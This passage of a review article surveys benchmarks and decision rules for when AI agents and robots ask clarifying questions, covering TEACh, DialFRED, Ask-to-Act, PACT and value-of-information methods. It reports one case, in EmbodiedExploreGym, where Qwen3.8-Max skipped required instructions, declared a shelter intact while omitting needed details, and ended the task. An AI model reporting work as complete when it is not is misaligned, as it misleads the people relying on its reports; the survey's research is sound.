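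Averaged over the incomplete versions, the models' question rates ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The harness made a bigger difference than the choice of model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% in one called OpenClaw. NullClaw accounts for nearly all of the variation between harnesses, since the other three had similar averages. Models also asked questions 6.3 percentage points more often in NullClaw than in the other harnesses on the complete versions, so some of the extra questions were probably unnecessary.

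The agents got no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because the agents rarely asked questions in those runs.

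### Whether one-way training is the cause

One-way benchmarks might explain why models follow instructions they should question. If an instruction could refer to either of two cups and no one can answer questions, guessing succeeds half the time and stopping to ask never does, so an agent trained to maximise its success rate should always guess.

Whether this explains the results depends partly on whether the models can notice a bad instruction. Yeke and colleagues' experiment with prompts suggests that they often can. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER abstained on 18.2% with the default prompt and on 93.6% when the researchers added a policy on when to abstain and a set of examples. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the models must already have had much of the ability they needed. This fits better with the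 idea that nothing had rewarded them for asking than with the idea that they never learned to ask.

The default prompt may also contribute to the low starting rates. It tells the model to be "concise and action-oriented" and to say what it would do to complete the task, but doesn't mention that the model may ask questions.

The 93.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt named the test's categories and used a request for "my favorite snack" as one of its examples. The test included no clear instructions, so there is no way to tell whether the model had become more discerning or just more reluctant, as the models in AbstainEQA had.

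*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), another test outside robotics, provides better evidence that the ability exists. It gave data-science agents paired clear and ambiguous tasks. In one set, the ambiguous version told the agent to predict "value" when the data had two plausible columns. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. But no model was reliable across both sets. In the other set, the missing information was how the result would be scored, and GPT-5.4 asked no questions under the same prompt. A more permissive prompt made agents ask more often when they should, but also led them to ask many needless questions on clear tasks.

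Robot benchmarks that allow no questions or feedback are unlikely to be the main reason these general models guess. Software agents guess in much the same way, and they can hardly have learned to do so from household simulators. A broader explanation is that training in many fields rewards finished work, though these experiments test neither explanation.

None of the studies reviewed here isolates one-way training as the cause. Doing so would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, letting only one ask questions and earn credit for useful ones, and then comparing both on clear and unclear instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) comes close to running half of this experiment by training a text-based agent to ask for clarification. The agent asks a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judges whether a question is needed 83.95% of the time. This shows that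 training can change a model's habit of not asking questions, but it doesn't show what caused the habit.

The case against one-way data is stronger for vision-language-action models, which can't ask anything in words. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight of them on instructions with a false or impossible premise. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, π<sub>0.5</sub> still completed the original task with the original object in 76.8% of attempts. Prompting models to check the premises first did not reliably help. It reduced how often OpenVLA completed the original task by 5.4 percentage points when the premise was false, but by 20.2 points when the instruction was valid.

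Training data is a plausible reason that current models fail to question wrong instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of tasks in a simulated environment, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the image alone mostly revealed what to do. A model can do well on such data while paying little attention to the instruction, in which case training does not push it to learn when an instruction is wrong.

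## Benchmarks with conversation, from recorded dialogue to live questions

If training data gives agents little reason to question an instruction, one remedy is to use data that contains conversation. Researchers have tried this with benchmarks in which the agent either reads a conversation that two people have already had or takes part in one itself.

Suppose the robot with the two cups receives a transcript in which an earlier helper asked "Which cup?" and the woman answered "The blue one." The robot only has to understand the answer, because someone else has already noticed the ambiguity and asked about it. In a live conversation, the robot would have to notice that there are two cups, judge that the difference matters, find a question that settles it and act on the reply. A transcript also covers only what the earlier helper needed to know. If that helper could see the cups on the counter,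 nobody mentioned where they were, and a robot that comes in by another door and can't see them has no way to ask.

### Conversations between other people

*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (2019) introduced CVDN, an early dataset of this kind, set in the same photographed buildings as Room-to-Room. Two crowd workers received a hint about an object in the goal room. According to *VISITRON* (2021), one worker, the Navigator, could walk, ask a question or declare that they had arrived. The other, the Guide, saw the best next steps from a route planner and answered in free text. *Vision-Dialog Navigation by Exploring Cross-modal Memory* (2020) reports that the dataset has 2,050 dialogues in 83 houses.

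Unlike the people who recorded the dialogues, the agents trained on this data could not ask questions. In the dataset's task, the agent reads the dialogue so far and moves towards the goal. Agents did better when they received more of the dialogue, so they made some use of it. *RMM* (2020) points out that the release had no evaluation for live dialogue, and provides one with two trained agents that question and answer each other.

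In *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to housework by pairing crowd workers as a Commander and a Follower in the simulator that ALFRED uses. The Commander could see the task, the remaining steps, a map and the location of any object, but could not touch anything. The Follower could act but didn't know the task. The two typed messages to each other without fixed turns, and sessions averaged about 14 messages and 132 Follower actions. The pairs completed 3,320 of 4,365 sessions, and 3,047 of the completed sessions went into the dataset.

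TEACh's tasks range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast, and they are harder than ALFRED's. Deitke and colleagues explain that ALFRED discards any scene its planner cannot solve, while TEACh discards a scene only if a person cannot solve it. In some kitchens the pot is too big for the sink, so the Follower has to fill it with a cup.

Dividing the knowledge this way gives the Follower a real reason to ask questions. But the Commander, like ALFRED's writers, has no personal interest in the result. Software assigns the task, and the coffee counts as made when a clean mug is full of it. The Follower can find out what the task is, but the Commander has no preferences about the coffee to discover.

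Padmakumar and colleagues built three tests from these sessions:

- Execution from Dialogue History (EDH) cuts each session into pieces at the messages. The agent receives everything said and done up to some point, and has to carry on until the next message.
- Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD) gives the agent the whole conversation at the start, and the agent has to do the whole task.
- Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC) has no transcript. One program plays the Commander, another plays the Follower, and they write their own messages.

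Only TATC requires an agent to say anything. TfD is close to a one-way benchmark, because the agent receives every answer before the question could have come up. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves compare it to ALFRED.

They tested the first two with the Episodic Transformer, a model designed for ALFRED that predicts the next action from the words, images and actions so far. On EDH, its versions succeeded in 3.9% to 5.7% of test episodes in unseen rooms. A version that received no words succeeded in 4.2%, so the conversation contributed very little. On TfD, the model succeeded in 0.17% of episodes in unseen rooms.

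For TATC, the team spent about 150 hours writing rules for both agents. These agents completed 24.4% of the sessions, including about half of the coffee tasks and none of the breakfast tasks. The Commander's messages were lists of actions with the screen position of each object to click on, so the Follower had nothing to ask. The completion rate therefore measures how well hand-written plans cover household tasks and provides almost no evidence about conversation. Deitke and colleagues report that a trained Follower, paired with a simple Commander that passed on the text of each next step, succeeded in almost no sessions. A later system, *JARVIS* (2022), tackles all three tests and includes a Follower that asks for help.

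### The trouble with copying people

Because the Followers were people, the data includes their mistakes and idle moments. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that this distorts both the scores and the training.

EDH counts an episode as a success only if the agent makes every relevant change that the human Follower made before the next message. If the human made coffee and then switched the machine off, an agent that makes the coffee but leaves the machine on fails, even though nobody mentioned switching it off. Min and colleagues found that about 36% of the human demonstrations in unseen validation rooms included changes that nothing in the dialogue called for. The version of the data they examined had already been filtered to remove irrelevant changes.

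The effect on training is clearer. In about 27% of the training demonstrations, the Follower did something to an object and immediately undid it, usually by putting it down and picking it up again. A person might do this while thinking or waiting for a reply. The Episodic Transformer, which learns by imitating these demonstrations, did it in 48% of tasks in unseen rooms and sometimes repeated the pair of actions ten times or more. FILM, which Min and colleagues adapted to TEACh, never did it. FILM also succeeded in 2.9% of TfD episodes in unseen validation rooms, compared with 0.5% for the Episodic Transformer.

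They also checked whether agents use the answers in a transcript. They picked out tasks in which the human Follower took an object from a closed container, such as a fork from a cupboard, because a Follower would normally have to ask where such an object was. These made up about a quarter of the validation tasks. None of the three systems they tested completed any of these tasks by using the answer.

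This score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The systems completed, by any means, at most 9.6% of these tasks in familiar rooms and 2.4% in unseen ones. An agent also got no credit on this measure for picking up a different fork from the table, though most people would be content with either. Still, an agent that does not use the answers in a transcript would probably gain little from being allowed to ask for more.

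### Predicting when a person would ask

Two projects set in worlds like the video game Minecraft separate the decision to ask a question from the rest of the task. In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, an Architect who can see a target structure tells a Builder how to make it from coloured blocks. In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted all 4,904 of the Builders' messages into eight types. About 24% asked for clarification, either of an instruction ("What color?") or of the task as a whole ("What are we building?"). Another 21% invited correction by asking whether work already done was right, such as "Is this the cross you wanted?"

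Shi and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether the human Builder's next move was to build, to ask for clarification or to say something else. It was right 80% of the time, but always predicting "build" would have been right 75% of the time. The model recognised 64% of the moments when a Builder asked for clarification, but it also predicted far too many such questions. The published figures imply that the Builder had asked for clarification in only about a third of the places where the model predicted it. In most of the others, the Builder had said something else, a category that includes checks on finished work.

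Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, collected a larger dataset for the IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) competitions. They began with full conversations, but 47 completed games with a median length of about an hour yielded only 126 clarifying questions. So they switched to a simpler task, in which one worker built whatever they liked for a minute and then described it as an instruction. A second worker tried to follow the instruction and, if it was unclear, said so and wrote a question.

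The second workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions, or 13%, as unclear. Most of their questions were about the colour, number or position of the blocks, or which existing blocks the writer meant. These writers had chosen what to make, unlike the workers who described ALFRED's videos. But each instruction stands alone in the dataset, so an agent cannot learn that a particular writer likes green.

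Mohanty and colleagues tested whether models could predict which instructions were unclear. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of unclear instructions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A language model that saw only the instruction scored 0.732, and adding a description of the blocks already in place raised this to 0.761. The small difference suggests that the models rely mostly on wording, like the trained models in AbstainEQA that did just as well with random images.

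A separate test measured how well models chose which question to ask. Models ranked a pool of existing questions instead of writing their own, and their score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the question the worker had actually asked. A model that always ranked this question second would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.596, and a standard keyword search scored 0.341. The measure is strict because only one question per instruction counts as correct, even though several might be sensible.

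Nobody answers the questions in this test, and no agent builds anything afterwards. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts people's questions, but not whether asking those questions would help.

### DialFRED, where the agent gets an answer

In DialFRED, the agent asks a question, gets an answer and then acts. Gao and colleagues made the benchmark by splitting and merging the steps of ALFRED's tasks into 25 types of short task, such as going to the microwave and opening it. They also left details out of the instructions, so "Open the microwave" may require the agent to cross the kitchen first, which it has to work out from where it is standing. The benchmark has 34,253 training tasks and 1,363 validation tasks in unseen rooms.

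The human part of the dataset contains 53,000 questions and answers, but no two people talked to each other. A worker watched a ten-second clip of the room just before the task, read the instruction, and picked the question that seemed most useful or typed a new one. The same worker then watched a recording of the task being done and answered their own question.

The ready-made questions are of three types: location (where an object is), appearance (what it looks like), and direction (which way to turn).

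Two workers chose questions for each of 29,376 tasks, and they seldom chose the same ones. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The questions may still have been good, since "Where is the knife?" and "Which direction should I turn to?" may be equally helpful to an agent looking for a knife. But the low agreement makes one person's choice a doubtful standard for judging an agent's questions, and the two Minecraft tests use that standard.

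During the test, an oracle answers the agent's questions by filling in templates, for example "The fork is behind you on the countertop." The agent has two parts. The questioner receives the instruction and the current image, and outputs either a question type and an object or a signal that it has no question. The performer, a version of the Episodic Transformer, receives the instruction along with any questions and answers, and chooses the actions.

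Gao and colleagues first trained the questioner to imitate the workers' choices. They then refined it by reinforcement learning, in which it learned by trial and error from a numerical reward for completing the task, less a small deduction for each question. This second stage used the validation tasks in familiar rooms, so the final questioner's scores there partly reflect tasks it had trained on. Its scores in unseen rooms are the fairer comparison.

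| What the performer receives | Questions per task | Success, familiar rooms | Success, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction only | 0 | 25.4% | 18.3% |
| Answers to all valid questions | 3.24 | 43.4% | 32.0% |
| Answers to a random type of question | 0.81 | 39.9% | 27.9% |
| An answer to a random question when it is unsure | 0.52 | 46.6% | 29.5% |
| Answers the trained questioner asks for at the start | 0.37 | 47.3% | 32.7% |
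| Answers the trained questioner asks for at any time | 0.71 | 47.8% | 33.6% |

Asking questions raises success in unseen rooms from 18.3% to 33.6%, with less than one question per task. But random questions bring it to 27.9%, nearly two thirds of the improvement. Learning what to ask, and when, adds the remaining 5.7 percentage points, or about 78 of the 1,363 tasks. The random method is a fairly strong baseline because, once it has drawn a type of question, it supplies the answers for every relevant object.

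Asking in the middle of a task helps even less. It adds 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 tasks, and nearly doubles the number of questions. When Gao and colleagues greatly reduced the penalty for asking and let the agent ask after every action, it asked 21 questions per task and succeeded in 34.7% of tasks. Even when given every valid answer at the start, the performer failed about two thirds of the tasks in unseen rooms, so most of its failures had little to do with missing answers.

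The trained questioner adapts to the answers it gets. When the oracle answered only half of the location questions, a questioner trained under that condition asked fewer of them and more questions about direction. Its success rate fell by just 1.4 points.

DialFRED is much weaker as a test of learning what a person wants. Of the trained agent's questions, 65% were about location and 21% about direction, which are facts about the scene. Appearance questions can settle what a request means, as in Gao and colleagues' example, where there are two knives on the table and the person explains that the knife is yellow. But no question is about a preference, and the oracle has no template for answering one. The oracle's answers also come from the simulator's data, so every user of the same kitchen would give the same reply. A questioner could therefore get a perfect score without learning what any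 particular user prefers.

### Questions the agent answers for itself

DialFRED's agent picks its questions from a short menu, whereas *ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) lets an agent compose questions freely while it works on TEACh's EDH episodes. The model, which adds several parts to the Episodic Transformer, assigns a probability to every possible action at each step. If no action stands out as the most likely, the agent considers asking a question.

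A planner then predicts the remaining steps of the task, such as "pick up potato". Another model writes questions that these predictions would answer. The agent then adds a suitable question and its answer to the information it has, and keeps them if they make its next action more certain.

The agent's own planner therefore answers the free-form questions, and only the template questions about location, appearance and direction draw on the simulator. The rule for keeping a question is also risky, because even a wrong answer can make an agent more certain. In one failure Shen and colleagues describe, the system wrongly predicted that a white table was black, and the agent went to a black object instead.

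The gains are small. Success in unseen rooms rose from 4.9% to 5.7% when the agent could use both kinds of question, and stayed at 4.9% when it could use only one. In a test with template questions in familiar rooms, the agent asked an average of 44 questions per task. Asking at every third step worked slightly better but took 102 questions. Few households would accept either number for a task like boiling a potato.

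### Talking to characters in a larger world

These systems all predate the current generation of general-purpose models. In *EmbodiedExploreGym*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models in November 2026. Their benchmark has 307 tasks in 11 simulated places, including a hospital, a supermarket and a village. Software tools handle the details of walking, so the model mainly decides where to go, what to look at and whom to talk to. In one task, the agent has to ask a kiosk clerk when people can register for flour, then go outside and tell a particular man.

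Ji and colleagues compare their benchmark with nine others, including ALFRED. They say that none of the nine has dialogue in which the agent writes its own messages or changes the instructions during a task, and that only EmbodiedEval and EmbodiedBench contain vague instructions. The comparison makes live dialogue look rarer than it is, because it leaves out TEACh and DialFRED. Its yes-or-no ratings are also coarse. For example, it rates ALFRED as having no vague instructions, although Deitke and colleagues list underspecified language among ALFRED's features.

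The table shows the share of tasks each model completed. The middle columns cover the three of the benchmark's five categories that are closest to conversation and memory.

| Model | Gathering and passing on information | Conditional or revised instructions | Memory | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 73.6% | 79.6% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.1% | 79.6% | 59.6% | 63.5% |
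| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 71.4% | 79.6% | 40.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.5% | 79.6% | 46.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 63.7% | 74.1% | 44.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 59.3% | 72.2% | 28.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 61.5% | 70.4% | 34.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 57.1% | 74.1% | 36.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57.1% | 68.5% | 17.3% | 48.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 53.9% | 61.1% | 17.3% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48.4% | 66.7% | 11.5% | 42.4% |
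| GPT-6-Luna | 14.3% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 14.0% |

Nearly all the models do best on conditional or revised instructions. In the revision tasks, new instructions arrive partway through, and the agent has to change its plan while keeping the parts that still apply. This skill is useful in a household, but here a character tells the agent what has changed, so the agent doesn't have to notice it. Scores vary much more between models on memory. The memory tasks cover only what the agent saw earlier in the same task, so they aren't evidence about remembering a person from one day to the next.

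The conversations are also simpler than they sound, because the characters give scripted replies once the agent is close enough. Phrasing a question well therefore matters much less than finding the right person and standing in the right place. In the flour task, the instruction even specifies what the agent should find out. The benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out an errand that involves talking, but it provides much weaker evidence on whether an agent notices that it needs to ask, which the models in RoboAbstention did badly.

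For six of the models, Ji and colleagues checked how much of the necessary information the agent had obtained in the tasks it failed. Of the 731 failures in tasks that required a character's reply, 417 ended before the agent had all the replies it needed. In the other 314, the agent had every reply and still failed. Missing facts about the scene were another large obstacle. Giving GPT-6-Sol a full map at the start raised its success rate from 52.8% to 73.0%.

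Persistence also mattered. Gemini-4-Argon and GPT-6-Astra both had to ask a woman in the street when a night inspection team would gather, and both were at first too far away to talk to her. GPT-6-Astra gave up after twelve decisions and correctly reported that it had not found out. Gemini-4-Argon walked to a crosswalk stripe beside her, asked again and learned the meeting time.

In another task, Qwen3.8-Max failed to get its inspection instructions. It inspected a roadside shelter anyway and told the recipient that everything was intact, leaving out the structural details the task required. The scripted reply was "Your statement has been recorded, thank you." The model treated this as confirmation that the job was done and ended the task. A person who needed those details would probably have complained.

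## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

Qwen3.8-Max should have asked what its recipient needed to know about the shelter. But an agent can also ask far too many questions. ELBA asked 44 per task, and the person has to answer every one. Designers therefore need a rule for when to ask, and decision theory has had one since the 1960s.

The value of a question is how much better the agent expects to do once it has heard the answer. The agent should ask only if this value is greater than the cost of interrupting the person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to agents built on language models. Let *b* stand for the agent's beliefs about what the person wants, and *V*(*b*) for the expected benefit of the best action under those beliefs. If a question *q* has possible answers *y* and costs *c* to ask, then

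net value of *q* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*) − *c*,

where *b*<sub>*y*</sub> is what the agent believes after hearing *y*. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats this until no question has a positive net value. Then it acts.

In the drinks example, 40% of people want coffee, 30% tea, 20% juice and 10% water. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without asking, the robot brings coffee, so *V*(*b*) is 0.4. Asking "What would you like to drink?" raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.6. If the robot instead asks "Would you like coffee?", it brings coffee after a yes. After a no, its best guess is tea, which is right half the time. It then brings the right drink 40% + 30% = 70% of the time overall, so this question is worth 0.3. If an interruption subtracts 0.4 from the value, the robot should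 ask the open question but not the yes-or-no one.

This calculation counts only today's drink. If the preference lasts and the robot remembers it, the same answer improves all fifty requests and is worth 30 drinks. The robot should then ask even if the question is more trouble than a wrong drink. Rules based only on the current task, such as Dong and colleagues', leave out these later benefits, so they undervalue questions about preferences in particular.

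Corrections can make a question unnecessary. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking first with acting and waiting for a possible correction. If saying "No, tea" is as much trouble as answering a question, and a wrong drink does no other harm, the robot should bring coffee without asking, because only 60% of people will have to say anything. This reasoning doesn't apply to slicing the only apple, because a correction would come too late. In a test on ambiguous factual questions with a small language model, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell once the simulated user could correct it.

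The rule depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Dong and colleagues tested theirs on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, all in text and with ready-made questions. It matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when each question cost 0.05, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. When each question cost 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. An agent that valued its questions correctly would not, on average, do worse by asking, so the model probably overestimated their value.

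### Rules that look only at uncertainty

Many systems use simpler rules that measure how unsure the agent is and ignore the consequences of a mistake. With one such rule, a confusion threshold, the agent asks a question when the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>, is below a fixed value. In the drinks example the gap is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so a robot with a threshold of 0.2 would ask.

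The same robot would also ask which of two mugs to use when the woman doesn't care. If it were 95% sure that she could drink cow's milk, it would pour the milk without checking, even though the remaining 5% might include an allergy. Designers also have to choose the threshold. Dong and colleagues tested a related rule, in which the agent keeps asking until its confidence in the best action reaches a set level. The best level was 0.9 when a question cost 0.01 or 0.02, but 0.5 when it cost 0.10.

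KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) replaced the hand-picked threshold with one that carries a statistical guarantee. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes how the method works. A language model proposes several actions and rates how likely each is to be right. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction to select which actions to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks for help.

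Conformal prediction needs a set of past instructions for which designers know the right action. For each instruction, they record the likelihood the model gave to the right action. They then choose a cut-off that these likelihoods reached in, say, 90% of cases, with a small adjustment for the number of cases. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action whose likelihood reaches the cut-off. As long as new instructions resemble the old ones, the right action will be among those it keeps at least 90% of the time, even if the model is overconfident.

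The guarantee holds on average across instructions, so the robot can still fail the same person every time. Suppose 92% of people take milk in their tea and the robot knows this. With a target success rate of 90%, it keeps only "add milk" and never asks, so it meets the target while the other 8% get milk in every cup. Designers could instead calibrate the robot on one person's requests, but they would first need to find out what that person wanted. Terashima and colleagues also point out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly.

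A threshold says when to ask but not what to ask. For that, many systems choose the question with the most information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. Terashima and colleagues calculate it as

*IG*(*a*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *a*),

where *C* is the set of objects the person might mean, *a* is a visible attribute such as colour, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With four equally likely cups, the entropy is 2 bits. If two cups are blue and two are white, asking about colour gains 1 bit and leaves two candidates. If each cup has different writing on it, asking about the writing gains 2 bits and settles the matter.

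A question can be informative but hard to answer. Terashima and colleagues therefore had 1,200 people look at pictures of objects, close them, and rank the objects' attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text and colour generally ranked highest, with material and size near the bottom. When two attributes offer the same information gain, their system asks about the one that ranks higher for that kind of object.

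The test used photographs of 120 scenes and requests such as "bring me a drink". After a person answered its one question, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The same vision-language model reached 79.4% when it could ask any question and 73.7% when it had to choose one attribute by itself. People also ranked the system's questions as the easiest to answer, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3. The test did not include a version of the system that used information gain without its ranking, so it is unclear how much that ranking helped. The system also treats all candidates as equally likely, so it ignores any information the robot already has about the person.

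*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents, scoring a question by how far the answer shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal. But reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. If the woman would be happy with any of four mugs and is equally likely to pick each, asking which one she wants gains 2 bits but has no value. Asking whether she can drink cow's milk gains only about 0.29 bits if the chance of a problem is 5%, yet it could prevent harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain instead of value. With GPT-5.4-mini on the factual questions, this version and another uncertainty-based method gave answers about as good as REVOIR's when the simulated user couldn't correct them, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

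### Ask-to-Act: learning to ask by trial and error

An agent can also learn from experience when to ask. Early work focused on navigation. Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning* presents the approach behind VNLA (vision-based navigation with language-based assistance). *Just Ask* (2019) let an agent that was following route directions ask for help when it was unsure. *Ask4Help* (2022) gave an existing agent a separate policy for requesting expert help, without retraining the agent. The policy learned to balance task performance against the amount of help it requested.

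Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained one model both to act and to ask. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to explore the home, find the cups and work out which one the person means. The task has five kinds of ambiguity:

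- The objects differ in appearance, such as a blue, a white and an orange shoe.
- They look alike but are in different places.
- They differ only in size.
- The robot has to combine appearance and location.
- The robot has to combine size with appearance or location.

The robot can ask three types of yes-or-no question, about whether the intended object has a certain appearance, location or size. At each step it either asks a question or chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the coffee table. The simulator carries out the movements, so the test measures the robot's decisions and not its ability to handle objects.

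Ramrakhya and colleagues started with a small vision-language model and trained it by reinforcement learning. A larger language model, Llama 3, helped to set the rewards. It received a full description of the room and the target object, then listed the steps the robot needed to complete and every sequence of questions that would identify the target efficiently. This took place before training, which was possible because the robot could ask only a limited range of questions. The reward at each step was

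The reward function adds 10 for success, 2.5 for a completed step of the task, and a reward for a useful question. It subtracts 0.05 for a question over budget and a further 0.01.

The rewards for useful questions add up to 1 over a task. The budget is the number of questions the agent may ask before the penalty applies, and by default it is the minimum needed to identify the object.

The trained agent leads its competitors by 10.4 to 16.5 percentage points in the latest version of the paper, compared with 19.1 to 40.3 in an earlier version. The table shows results from the earlier version, which probably overstate the agent's lead. "New tasks" also take place in new scenes and require more questions than the training tasks did. The last column gives the ratio of questions asked to questions needed, in new scenes and in new tasks.

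| Agent | Success, new scenes | Success, new tasks | Questions asked per question needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a full text description of the home and worked examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with a text description of what it has seen and worked examples | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Small model trained to imitate solutions | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
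| Small model trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| The same, without the ability to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Random choice of object, with a perfect planner | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |

The bottom two rows are the most useful for judging one-way benchmarks. An agent trained with reinforcement learning but unable to ask questions did no better than picking a cup at random. This is the error floor from the argument about silent agents. The result follows largely from the task's design, since several candidates always fit the instruction and only one is the target. It doesn't show how often requests in real households are this ambiguous.

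Agents that could ask questions also did poorly when they weren't rewarded for asking useful ones. One, rewarded only for success, never completed a task. Another was rewarded for approaching, picking up and placing the target. In new scenes, it asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed and succeeded 34.9% of the time, about as often as the agent that couldn't ask. It also had no reward for looking for the other cups first, so the missing reward for questions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result supports the suspicion that agents ask poorly partly because their training doesn't reward them for asking well.

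Ramrakhya and colleagues' comparison of asking and non-asking agents comes close to testing whether one-way training makes models guess. But they did not let the non-asking agent ask questions afterwards, and their tasks include no instructions clear enough that an agent should act without asking.

They also trained agents with larger budgets, allowing one, two or four questions more than necessary. Both the success rate and the number of questions per task rose with the budget. They suggest that a designer could choose the budget to suit the user, because some people would accept more mistakes in return for fewer interruptions. How often someone wants to hear questions is itself a preference, but the agent in Ask-to-Act doesn't learn it. The agent doesn't learn anything else about a person either, because each episode has a new target and answers from earlier episodes don't help.

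### PACT: asking over several days

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a simulated robot in a household with a simulated person for several days, so the robot can use one day's answers on the next. Each day has twelve one-hour steps, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Every hour the person has an intention that involves several tasks. The robot watches the first task and has to work out how to help with the rest.

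In the easier version, each intention consists of three tasks of picking up and placing objects, and the robot gets a written description of the first. In the harder version, there are five tasks with freer movements, and the robot sees only a video. He and colleagues ran both versions with one person for five days and with three people taking turns over nine days, in scenes that either stayed the same or changed.

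The robot repeats the following steps every hour:

1. It lists the person's possible intentions, using what it sees, the time of day and its record of earlier hours and days, and discards the unlikely ones.
2. It decides whether to ask about the intention. If it asks, the answer replaces its own guess.
3. It lists the tasks that would serve this intention and again discards the unlikely ones.
4. It decides whether to ask which task or object the person needs help with.
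5. It acts, observes the result and any feedback, and adds everything to its record.

The robot can ask only a limited number of questions each day. The main comparison is with No-Ask, a robot that makes the same inferences but skips steps 2 and 4. No-Ask can still learn something about how its help turned out from its record of earlier days, so it is not a one-way agent. The comparison measures what questions add for a robot that already has other ways to learn about the person.

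He and colleagues tested eight rules for deciding when to ask. Five only prompt a language model, for instance by showing it two examples or having it reason about what remains uncertain. The other three learn from each day's results. ASK-SFT imitates labels that show when a question was needed, and ASK-RL uses reinforcement learning. ASK-L2D learns by weighing the cost of a question, *c*<sub>ask</sub>, against the cost of an error, *c*<sub>err</sub>. Under its training objective, the best policy is to ask whenever the chance of an error is greater than *c*<sub>ask</sub>/*c*<sub>err</sub>, which is the value-of-a-question rule when asking always prevents the error.

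Robots generally inferred the person's needs better when they could ask questions, especially in the harder version. Part of this gain is automatic, because an answer replaces the robot's guess with the simulator's true value. The differences between the asking rules are therefore more informative. The prompt with two examples produced high task accuracy but also the most questions. A prompt without examples produced many questions with less benefit. ASK-RL and ASK-L2D were also accurate, and they asked less often.

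Under the two learned rules, the robot often asked many questions at the start and fewer later. A robot should behave this way if it learns something lasting about the person from early answers. With the two-example prompt, it kept asking about tasks throughout, especially when the person or the scene changed. The decline under the learned rules is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the robot had learned someone's preferences, because the rules were also retrained every evening and may simply have become better at predicting when a question is needed, whoever the person is.

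### What different scoring rules charge for a question

To compare robots that ask different numbers of questions, He and colleagues introduce a measure called Clarification Utility:

*U* = accuracy / (1 + question rate),

where the question rate is the average number of questions per step. A robot that helps correctly 90% of the time and asks one question every two hours scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time gets the same score. With one question every hour, even a perfect robot scores only 0.5, so it cannot beat a silent robot that is right more than half the time.

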